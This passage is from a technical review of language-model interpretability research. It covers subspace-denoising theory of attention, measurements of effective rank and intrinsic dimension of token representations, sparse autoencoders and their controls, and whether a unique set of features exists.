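$$z = U_k a + \sum_{j\neq k} U_j e_j.$$

The first term is the signal, where $a$ is a list of $p$ random numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The other terms are noise, which pushes the token out of its own subspace and into those of the other groups. Their random numbers have a smaller standard deviation, $\delta$.

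Attention can counteract the noise if there is one head for each subspace, and head $k$ uses $U_k$ to compute its queries, keys and values. The head then works as follows:

1. It projects every token onto subspace $k$. This keeps the whole signal of the tokens in group $k$, but only some noise from the others.
2. It computes the inner products between the projected tokens and turns them into weights with a softmax.
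3. It replaces every weight above a threshold $\tau$ with $\tau$ and every other weight with zero.
4. It adds the weighted sum of the projected tokens, multiplied by a step size $\eta$, to each token's representation.

Wang and colleagues define a group's signal-to-noise ratio as the length of the part of its representations that lies inside its subspace, divided by the length of the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions and with high probability, each layer multiplies this ratio by the same factor:

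$$\text{SNR}^{(l+1)} = (1+\eta\tau)\,\text{SNR}^{(l)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.6$, for example, the ratio grows by 30% per layer and is about 23 times as large after twelve layers.

In the proof, a token's inner product with itself is about $p$, while its inner product with another token in the group is typically about $\sqrt p$. The softmax therefore gives nearly all the weight to the token itself, and the head adds a copy of the token's signal without changing the noise. For tokens from other groups, no weight exceeds the threshold, so the head adds nothing.

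Each token in this form of attention attends only to itself, whereas attention blocks in a language model mainly move information between tokens. The proof also assumes that the subspaces are known and the same in every layer. It requires $p$ to be at least $64(\sqrt{\ln N}+1)^2$, which is more than 800 dimensions even for 1,000 tokens, and $\delta$ to be below 1/64, so the tokens must start close to their subspaces. These bounds are probably much stricter than necessary, since the method also worked in simulations with $\delta$ at 0.2 and 0.5.

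### The attention-only model and GPT-2

Wang and colleagues then trained language models with attention blocks but no feed-forward blocks. These models use an ordinary softmax and learn different matrices for each layer. In one version, each head uses a single matrix for queries, keys and values, as in the theory, while in the other it uses three separate matrices, as in a standard transformer. For comparison, they also trained the smallest GPT-2 model on the same web text. They tested all the models on other datasets without further training.

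| Model | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Loss on WikiText | Loss on PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix per head, base | 24 | 102 million | 25% | 4.65 | 6.03 |
| One matrix per head, medium | 36 | 182 million | 29% | 4.22 | 5.08 |
| Separate matrices | 24 | 122 million | 38% | 4.19 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 base | 12 | 124 million | 40% | 4.13 | 5.75 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and lower losses are better. The version with separate matrices nearly matches GPT-2 at the same size. The version that follows the theory does much worse than GPT-2 on LAMBADA even with almost 50% more parameters, although at that size it does better than GPT-2 on PTB.

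Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a small language model can do without feed-forward blocks if it has more attention layers. The results are too weak to show, as the paper concludes, that subspace denoising is the core mechanism behind the effectiveness of transformers. The model that came closest to GPT-2 is the one whose attention can do something other than denoise, and a benchmark score doesn't show whether a trained model's token representations lie near subspaces.

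The attention step with one matrix per head comes from an earlier design called CRATE. Yu and colleagues (2023) derived CRATE's layers from an objective that rewards sparsity and compression towards subspaces. On the ImageNet image classification test, CRATE reached 79.5% accuracy with 39 million parameters, and the attention-only model reached 71.7% with 22 million. These results show that networks built on this principle can work, but ordinary transformers may have learned to work differently.

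### How well does the model fit the two hypotheses?

Wang and colleagues' model fits the linear representation hypothesis, because each representation is a weighted sum of fixed directions. It fits the superposition hypothesis much less well, although they say it aligns well with both.

If $K$ subspaces with $p$ dimensions each are all perpendicular, $Kp$ can't exceed $d$. The model then has at most as many directions as dimensions, which rules out superposition. Wang and colleagues consider it harmless to assume the subspaces are perpendicular because random low-dimensional subspaces nearly are, and they expect the analysis to extend to subspaces that aren't perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but the proof requires subspaces with roughly 800 dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size typically contain a pair of directions,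 one from each, with a cosine of about 0.8.

Adding subspaces also adds noise, because a token has a noise term for every subspace except its own. If we ignore overlaps, the signal has a squared length of about $p$ and the noise has a squared length of about $\delta^2(K-1)p$. With a million subspaces, $\delta$ would have to be below 0.001 for the signal to be larger than the noise.

The other mismatch is that the model by Wang and colleagues assigns each token to a single subspace, and different subspaces have no direction in common. In the earlier example, the token "Paris" has the features "French", "city", "rail" and "after preposition". In the English sentence "The train leaves from Paris", the token would have all of these features except "French". Under the superposition hypothesis, the two tokens lie in different subspaces that have three directions in common. In the model, they could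 share features only if they belonged to the same group. Both would then almost certainly have a nonzero value for "French", because the signal gives every direction in the subspace a random value.

The model therefore describes tokens that fall into a limited number of separate categories. A 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 1,024 perpendicular four-dimensional subspaces, whereas superposition allows a different subspace for each combination of active features.

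### What can a sparse dictionary prove?

Wang and colleagues cite three studies that rebuild representations as sparse sums as evidence that token representations lie on a union of subspaces. Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. Engels and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find multidimensional features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and Luo and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary of concepts.

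The rebuilt vectors in such a study are sparse sums, so they always lie on a union of subspaces, whatever the original data looked like. The evidence about the real representations therefore comes from the reconstruction error, which measures how far they are from the rebuilt vectors.

A dictionary can reconstruct representations with a small error even if they don't lie in a union of low-dimensional subspaces. For example, if 90% of the variance in a layer lies along 20 directions, a dictionary containing those directions could explain 90% of the variance with 20 terms per token, even if the data is a single cloud. A suitable control would be random data whose variance in each direction matches that of the real representations. If the real representations are sparse sums, a dictionary should do clearly better on them than on the control. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) also caution in *Dimensional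 Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the practical success of these methods is not a direct test of the superposition hypothesis.

The dictionaries also don't look like a set of perpendicular subspaces. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that dictionaries for the residual stream could have at least four times as many directions as dimensions before some features went unused.

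Anthropic researchers used a control of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each vocabulary token and each layer, they computed a vector for how strongly a small change in the representation affects the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. They call the set of all weighted sums of a few of these vectors, with no negative weights, the J-space. It is a union of cones, each of which is the part of a subspace that a few of the vectors can reach without negative weights.

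They then rebuilt token representations from these vectors, adding one at a time, and did the same with an equal number of random directions. In the middle layers, the vectors improved the reconstruction more than random directions did, up to a median of about 25 vectors per token. These 25 explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the random directions explained. The full set of vectors spanned most of the residual stream.

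So each token has a component in a subspace with about 25 dimensions, and the subspace differs between tokens, much as the joint model predicts. But most of the representation lies outside this component. The rest could be a sparse sum of other features, but this measurement doesn't test whether it is.

The J-space component matters more than its size suggests. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then replaced that item's vector with another item's. They split each concept's vector into its J-space component, with a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though the researchers had scaled both changes to the same length. Measuring variance alone can therefore miss a component that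 matters a lot to the output.

### How many directions do all tokens use together?

Wang, Ge and colleagues measured the space that all tokens in a layer span together. They collected 10 million vectors from a layer, subtracted the average and computed the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components. From these they calculated the effective rank:

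$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

If all $d$ singular values are equal, the effective rank is $d$. If the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is about 2.2, although the first direction accounts for 97% of the variance. The measure thus gives considerable weight to weak directions, and a high effective rank doesn't mean that the variance is evenly spread.

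In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the residual stream and the outputs of the feed-forward block had effective ranks of around 90% of the maximum, compared with around 60% for the outputs of the attention block. The pattern was similar in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

In a second test, Wang, Ge and colleagues measured how many directions the model needs. They set a block's output or the residual stream to zero, which makes the model's predictions much worse, and then restored the principal components one at a time, starting with the strongest. Recovering 99% of the lost performance took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream, so even weak directions in the residual stream matter for prediction.

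The high effective rank is strong evidence that token representations don't all lie in one low-dimensional subspace. It is compatible with the representations being sparse sums, but it isn't evidence for this, because random vectors would also have a high effective rank.

The result for attention outputs does show a restriction to a subspace, though one with roughly 2,500 dimensions. The main cause seems to be the matrix that maps the heads' results back into the residual stream, which strongly shrinks some directions. The heads' subspaces also overlap, so together they cover fewer dimensions than perpendicular subspaces would. In sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, layers and blocks with a lower effective rank had more "dead" features, which never become active. Wang, Ge and colleagues reduced the number of dead features by starting training with directions inside the subspace, but they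 leave open why low rank and dead features occur together.

### How many ways can a representation vary locally?

Intrinsic dimension is instead the number of independent ways a point can move while staying within the data, which can be curved. Months of the year arranged on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number fixes the position, even though the circle spans a plane. A curve that winds through all 4,096 dimensions would also have an intrinsic dimension of 1.

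A common method, TwoNN, estimates the intrinsic dimension of a set of points from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly in $r$ dimensions, the number of points within a given distance grows as the distance to the power $r$. The probability that the second neighbour is more than $\mu$ times as far away as the first is then $\mu^{-r}$. For $\mu = 2$, this is 50% on a line, 25% in a plane and about 0.1% in ten dimensions. The estimated dimension is therefore higher when the two distances tend to be more similar.

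In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues used a version of this method that compares more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise. They studied five models with 4,096 dimensions, using samples of 10,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks and taking the last token's representation from each sequence. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 in all five models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six smaller models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions. The peak hardly changed with the model's number of dimensions.

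These estimates are low partly because the method underestimates high dimensions when there are few points. By a rough calculation, it would give an estimate of about 400 for 10,000 random points spread equally over 4,096 dimensions. The estimates for language models are far lower, so they also reflect a property of the data, but that property could simply be that some directions have much more variance than others. Random data with the same variance in each direction would again be the right control.

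It would be reasonable to conclude that about ten or twenty features are active on each token if neighbouring tokens always had the same active features. But with a huge number of possible combinations and only 10,000 sequences, a token's nearest neighbours will usually have different active features. The distances between them then depend on which features differ as well as on how strong they are, so the estimate no longer measures the dimension of a single subspace. Both hypotheses also require the data to be flat, which a low intrinsic dimension does not show.

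Changes in intrinsic dimension from layer to layer may be more informative than the values themselves. In most of the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the intrinsic dimension rose around layer 6 or 7 of 32, peaked, and had fallen again by about layer 20. Shuffling the words removed most of the peak, and untrained models had none, so it seems to come from learned processing of language. The peak is also roughly where probes for grammar and meaning start to work reasonably well. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall, with a somewhat later peak that is visible from early in training. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani and colleagues also found an early peak in protein transformers. In their image models, the maximum intrinsic dimension grew with model size, reaching 28 and 32 in the two larger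 ones.

This profile fits poorly with the idea that every layer compresses tokens towards low-dimensional subspaces. If the early layers mainly removed noise, we would expect the intrinsic dimension to fall from the start. Compression is more plausible in the later layers. For example, a model about to answer a multiple-choice question has to represent little besides which of a few letters to output. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) examined models answering such questions, and found lower dimensions in the last layers when the representations were grouped more clearly by the answer letter.

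### Are token embeddings a smooth surface?

Intrinsic dimension is usually reported as one number per layer, which makes most sense if the data have the same dimension everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this assumption on the fixed vectors in the embedding matrix. A manifold is a smooth surface that looks flat up close, though it may be curved and have many dimensions. If the vectors lie on a manifold of dimension $d$, the number of other tokens within a radius $r$ of any token should grow as $r^d$. Plotting the logarithm of that number against the logarithm of $r$ should then give a straight line with slope $d$.

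Robinson and colleagues looked for tokens where the slope changes abruptly. They also tested for a more permissive structure, called a fiber bundle, in which the slope may fall but not rise as the radius grows.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
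| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails, but a manifold has to be smooth at every point, so a few clear failures are enough to reject the hypothesis that the tokens lie on one. Three of the models also have tokens that fail the more permissive test. GPT-2 has 12 such tokens at smaller radii and 7 at larger ones. Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or can appear only at the start of a word, and some have several meanings.

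Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a very strongly curved manifold could also fail the test, which is valid only at radii where the surface doesn't bend too sharply. They had to estimate that limit by inspecting graphs for a sample of tokens. Even so, a single figure for the dimension means little, because the table's median for GPT-2's embeddings is 389 or 14 depending on the radius.

Failing these tests is not evidence against a union of subspaces, because such a union is generally not a manifold either. Take two perpendicular planes that cross, with points spread evenly over both, and start from a point in one plane at a distance of 1 from the other. Up to a radius of 1, the number of neighbours grows as $r^2$. Beyond that, the count includes points from the second plane and is proportional to $2r^2 - 1$. The slope jumps from 2 to 4 at a radius of 1 and then falls back towards 2.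 The more permissive test rejects this kind of rise. Crossing subspaces could therefore explain the irregular tokens, but so could many other shapes, and the test can't distinguish between them. It also covers only the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has added any context.

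## Can token representations be rebuilt from a few features at a time?

Measuring the dimension of token representations can't show whether they are sparse sums, because many other shapes give similar measurements. A more direct test is dictionary learning, which searches a large collection of vectors for a list of directions, the dictionary, such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. The joint model implies that such a list exists. But a dictionary can rebuild the vectors well even if its directions differ from the ones the language model uses, and much of the disagreement about these methods is about this problem.

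### Word senses as a sparse sum

The sparse sums that Arora and colleagues found in word vectors follow from a theory about words with several senses. Suppose a word has one sense in $f_1$ of its occurrences and another in $f_2$. If each sense had its own vector, the theory predicts that the word's vector would be approximately

$$v \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_2.$$

To test this on known senses, Arora and colleagues picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one made-up word, and learned a vector for it. With ten pairs, the learned and predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.90 or 0.91, depending on the type of word vector. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average cosine was still above 0.7. Unrelated vectors in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06. The lowest average squared error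 was still 29% of the predicted vector's squared length, so the match was not exact.

The formula can't identify the senses of a real word like "tie", because infinitely many combinations of vectors add up to the same result. Arora and colleagues solved this by making words share directions. They looked for directions $A_1, \ldots, A_m$ and coefficients $\alpha_{w,j}$ that minimise

$$\sum_w\Big\lVert v_w - \sum_{j=1}^m\alpha_{w,j}A_j\Big\rVert^2,$$

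with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients per word. The algorithm alternates between two steps: it finds the best coefficients for the current directions, then improves the directions for those coefficients.

Arora and colleagues called the roughly 2,000 shared directions "atoms of discourse" and used at most five for each word. For "tie", they found atoms close to "trousers", "scoreline" and "wires", and a mistaken one close to "soprano". Khodak, Risteski and colleagues used the same method to build databases of word senses in French and Russian in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017). They found that the atoms become repetitive when there are more than a few thousand.

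Arora and colleagues also gave the algorithm a word and 20 lists of related terms, some describing the word's real senses and others describing senses of other words. When it chose four lists, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the real senses, about as well as non-native English speakers with years of practice. This is good evidence that the atoms capture meaning, but Arora and colleagues don't report how much of the word vectors the atoms rebuild.

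These are also fixed word vectors, which contain all of a word's senses, whereas a token representation of "tie" should contain only the sense that fits the sentence.

### One dictionary for all of BERT's layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the idea to tokens in context. They used BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Because each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, they expected directions to persist, and learned one dictionary for all the layers together. For each vector $x$, they found non-negative coefficients that minimise

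$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert x - \sum_j\alpha_jA_j\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j\alpha_j.$$

The second part, which replaces the fixed limit on the number of directions, is a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

One direction responded to the word "left". At the input, its coefficient was about the same for the verb ("he left the house") as for other uses ("the left hand"). By layer 4, the coefficient alone almost separated the verb from the other uses. A classifier that used only this number identified the verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. The single-direction classifier had a somewhat easier task, because it had to learn only one word.

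Other directions responded to patterns nobody had thought to look for. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". The share of its 200 strongest responses that fitted this pattern was 0% in layers 4 and 6, 64.5% in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. Finding such unexpected features is the main advantage of learning a dictionary, because a linear probe can find only features that a researcher has named beforehand.

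### How a sparse autoencoder works

Yun and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for every vector, with up to 1,000 steps each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates the coefficients in a single step. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following standard design:

1. The encoder computes one coefficient for each dictionary direction. It takes the inner product of the token representation $h$ with a vector $e_i$, adds a bias $b_i$, and applies a ReLU:

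$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i^\top h + b_i).$$

2. The decoder multiplies each direction $u_i$ by its coefficient and adds up the results, along with a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat h = c + \sum_i z_iu_i.$$

3. Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to minimise the average of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\lVert u_i\rVert.$$

Many researchers call the coefficients "latents", a term that doesn't assume they match the model's own features. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty rewards using few latents. The penalty includes the length of $u_i$ because the network could otherwise avoid it by making the coefficients tiny and the vectors $u_i$ long.

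The penalty also pushes coefficients below their true values. Suppose a single direction of length 1 is active with a true value of 1, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The correct coefficient gives a loss of $0 + 0.2 = 0.2$, but a coefficient of 0.9 gives a lower loss of $0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19$. Shi and colleagues review several designs that avoid this problem. Gated SAEs determine whether a latent is active separately from how large it is. TopK SAEs drop the penalty, keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token, and set the rest to zero.

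A one-step encoder is less powerful than the search used in compressed sensing, but some researchers consider this an advantage because a search might find features that the neurons in the next layer couldn't use. Shi and colleagues trace this argument to Bricken and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic. Nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### How researchers measure success

The average number of nonzero latents per token, called $L_0$, measures how sparse the reconstruction is. The explained variance, which is the $R^2$ for the whole vector, measures how accurate it is.

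The J-space experiments showed that variance can be a poor guide to what affects the model's output, and Shi and colleagues describe another case. An SAE assigned 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction, but replacing the component along that direction with values from other texts hardly changed the output, except at the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and its later representations used only two latents for that direction.

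Researchers therefore also replace $h$ with $\hat h$ during a forward pass and measure how much worse the predictions become. They often report "loss recovered", which compares the resulting increase in loss with the increase from deleting the representation. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.4 with the reconstruction, and 12 when the representation is set to zero. The loss recovered is $(12-3.4)/(12-3) = 96\%$. If researchers instead set the representation to its average and the loss rises only to 7, the same SAE scores $(7-3.4)/(7-3) = 90\%$. Despite these high scores, the loss increase of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a third.

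None of these measures shows whether the latents are meaningful. To find out, researchers usually ask a language model to describe what activates a latent, then test how well the description predicts the latent's activity on new text.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues found interpretable latents in a one-layer transformer, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* found them in somewhat larger models. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

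| Latents | Never active in 10 million tokens | Remaining latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

On average, each SAE used fewer than 300 latents per token, which for the largest was at most about one in 40,000 of its working latents. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

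Dead latents waste much of a large dictionary. According to Shi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept dead latents to 7% of the 16 million in an SAE trained on GPT-4 activations. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and trained dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents did not. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents in very wide SAEs were dead.

Templeton and colleagues tested what activates individual latents and how those latents affect the model's output. Almost all of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge, including in Japanese, Russian and Greek. The latent also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Some of its weaker activations were on other landmarks and similar bridges. When the researchers fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal value,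 the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

This value is far larger than ordinary text produces, so the experiment shows what the direction can do but gives much less evidence of how the model normally uses it. The tests on computer code are more specific. One latent responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising it made the model invent an error message for correct code, and setting it to a strongly negative value made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there. Another latent responded to functions that perform addition. When the researchers activated it for a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3.

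Turning a latent off avoids extreme values. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and set each active latent to zero to see how this affected the choice between "sad" and "happy". Of the two latents that contributed most to "sad", one responded to people wanting to be alone and the other to expressions of sadness. This supports the view that the model uses information along these directions in ordinary processing.

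These latents were hand-picked, but Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents easier to interpret on average. In a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers, so most were not simply copies of neurons.

Even in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the text. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. However, a reconstruction can still represent a concept that lacks its own latent by combining others. For example, latents for "large city that isn't a capital"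 and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

### Do the results depend on what the network learned?

An SAE might find interpretable latents in almost any network that processes text, so one control is to train an SAE on a transformer with random weights. Shi and colleagues describe a version that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) ran on models that read lists of chess moves, where researchers know the correct board position. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well individual latents matched properties of the board, and how well the high-precision latents together could rebuild it.

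| Method | Matching board properties | Rebuilding the board |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAE clearly found information that the model had learned, though much less than the probes did. But scores like these can be misleading. In layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, the SAE scored 0.52 at rebuilding the board because many pieces were still on their starting squares. Leaving out those squares reduced the score to 0.01.

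The standard scores are less reliable for language, where no one has a list of the correct features. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) later benchmarked SAEs for language models and found that one measure of how well latents separate concepts was higher for the random model than for the trained one. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the measure depends on the accuracy of the model's own probes, which was much lower for the random model to begin with.

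Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Shi and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
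|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one property of an answer | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These controls seriously weaken high scores as evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Part of the reason may be that descriptions are easy to write. As Shi and colleagues note, the texts that most strongly activate even a random direction can support a confident description.

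The SAE can still learn under these controls, however. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when to activate each latent, and the tests of descriptions and concept detection measure only that. The cosine limit also allows a direction of the form $0.8r + 0.6v$, where $r$ is the random start and $v$ is any learned direction perpendicular to $r$. Such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature direction, far more than unrelated directions usually have.

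Fully trained SAEs had a larger advantage when researchers could use five latents to detect a concept. They also did much better than an SAE with a frozen random decoder in a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025), which uses sentences like the earlier one about Anna, Ben and the book. In that test, changing a few latents must affect GPT-2's answer in the same way as inserting the whole representation from a different sentence. The learned directions therefore matter here. This result and the chess result are the best evidence that SAEs recover something specific to the trained model, but both come from narrow tasks.

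A 2026 audit by Chanin raises further doubts about the benchmarks. He built artificial data with 16,384 known directions and an ideal dictionary that contained 4,096 of them with exactly the right coefficients. On one standard measure of how well a dictionary separates concepts, this ideal dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. In a comparison of SAE variants on language models, only 7 of 34 versions of the benchmark scores differed between variants by more than chance would explain.

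### Comparisons with simpler methods

If a concept corresponds to a single latent, it should be easy to detect from a few labelled examples, since one only has to find the right latent. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs have an advantage when data are scarce, when one class is rare, when some labels are wrong, and when the test data differ from the training data. Shi and colleagues report that SAE-based probes did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in all four situations, although they won on some individual datasets. Adding SAE-based probes to a set of other methods didn't consistently help.

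Using their AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning, probes and differences of means, and found that SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts or at steering. SAEs do beat other methods that work without labels. In the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), they detected concepts better than neurons or principal components did.

These results favour the simpler methods for detecting or steering towards a known concept. They are weaker evidence about the linear representation hypothesis, since a probe and a difference of means also rely on linear directions, and they don't refute the sparse sum. They suggest that single latents often fail to match the concepts people choose to test. The SAE may have learned the wrong directions, or the model's features may differ from the concepts people labelled.

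### A dictionary can fail even when the hypotheses are true

Artificial data can distinguish these possibilities, because the researcher chooses the true features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated vectors as sparse sums of them, so both hypotheses were true by construction. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature.

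When all the features were equally common, two popular SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine of at least 0.8 with any direction in the dictionary. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same kind of data, so the failure came from the method. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in text, the designs recovered between 7% and 43% of the directions. Nearly all the directions that the two popular designs found belonged to the most common features.

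An SAE can reconstruct vectors accurately without finding the true directions because, in a crowded space, many combinations of directions add up to almost the same vector. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that more powerful encoders can make this problem worse. Encoders that choose latents one after another used the overlaps between the true directions to reduce the reconstruction error without recovering them.

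An SAE can also learn the right direction for a feature but fail to activate the corresponding latent. In a small artificial network, Bal (2026) identified 22 features that each matched a dictionary direction with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, the latents for 2 of these features stayed at zero whenever the feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded SAE this happened for up to 17. A researcher who turned off such a latent to remove its feature would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature.

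So poor latents are only weak evidence against the hypotheses, and a good reconstruction does little to show that the latents are correct. Different training runs can also produce different dictionaries, which raises the question of whether a single correct set of latents exists.

### What the sparse sum leaves out

The part of a representation that an SAE fails to rebuild, $h - \hat h$, is often called its "dark matter". If it consisted only of features too rare for the dictionary to include, a larger dictionary should gradually remove it. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to the share of variance that SAEs with $n$ latents leave unexplained in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

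$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

The formula gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary. This limit is an extrapolation beyond the tested sizes, so it doesn't rule out a lower figure with a better method.

The missing part is partly predictable. Engels and colleagues predicted it with a linear function of the original representation, with an average $R^2$ per coordinate between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the SAE. They predicted its squared length better, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Coefficients that are too small would produce this kind of error. For example, if every coefficient were 10% too low and nothing else were wrong, the error would be a tenth of the sum and therefore easy to predict.

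The error also matters for attempts to explain a model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a related method with 10 million latents to approximate the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model, then traced how the input influenced the output. Paths that ran entirely through latents accounted for 61% of the weighted influence, and the other 39% passed through at least one error term.

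Engels and colleagues suggest that representations may contain a dense component in addition to the sparse sum, spread over so many directions that no small set of them could rebuild it. Even a perfect dictionary would then leave a large residual $\xi$, so a dense component would be a problem for the joint model itself, unlike rare features or coefficients that are too small.

A control by Gao and colleagues fits this idea. They trained SAEs on random vectors with a bell-curve distribution and as many dimensions as the real representations. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by only about 3%. For real representations from GPT-2 small, it reduced the part of the error above the fitted limit by roughly a sixth. If real representations contained a random component of this kind, it would leave an error that hardly shrinks as the dictionary grows, much like the limits in these formulas.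 The contrast also shows that real representations have structure that a dictionary can use, although some of it could come simply from unequal variance between directions, since the control matched only the number of dimensions.

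## Is there one correct set of features?

Equally accurate dictionaries for the same language model can contain different directions, and researchers disagree about why. The model may have a definite set of features that current methods fail to find, or there may be many equally good ways to divide up its representations.

### When does the data determine the directions?

Suppose a layer represents "code" along $(1,0)$ and "Python" along $(0,1)$, and each feature has the value 1 when it is active. Whether anyone can recover these directions depends on which features occur together in the text:

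| Texts | Vectors | Sparsest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Python code only | $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| Python code and other code | $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ |
| Python code, other code, and prose about Python | $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ | $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, if it has only two directions and no negative coefficients |

In the first row, the two features always occur together, so nothing distinguishes them from a single feature, "Python code", and more text of the same kind wouldn't help. If their values varied independently, we could find the plane they span from the data, but not necessarily the two directions. For example, if coefficients can be negative, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ would rebuild every vector just as well.

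In the second row, the true directions can reconstruct everything, but they need two active features for Python code. The incorrect dictionary needs only one, so a method that rewards sparsity selects it. The true directions have the advantage only in the third row, and even there a dictionary that allows a third direction could become sparser by adding $(1,1)$.

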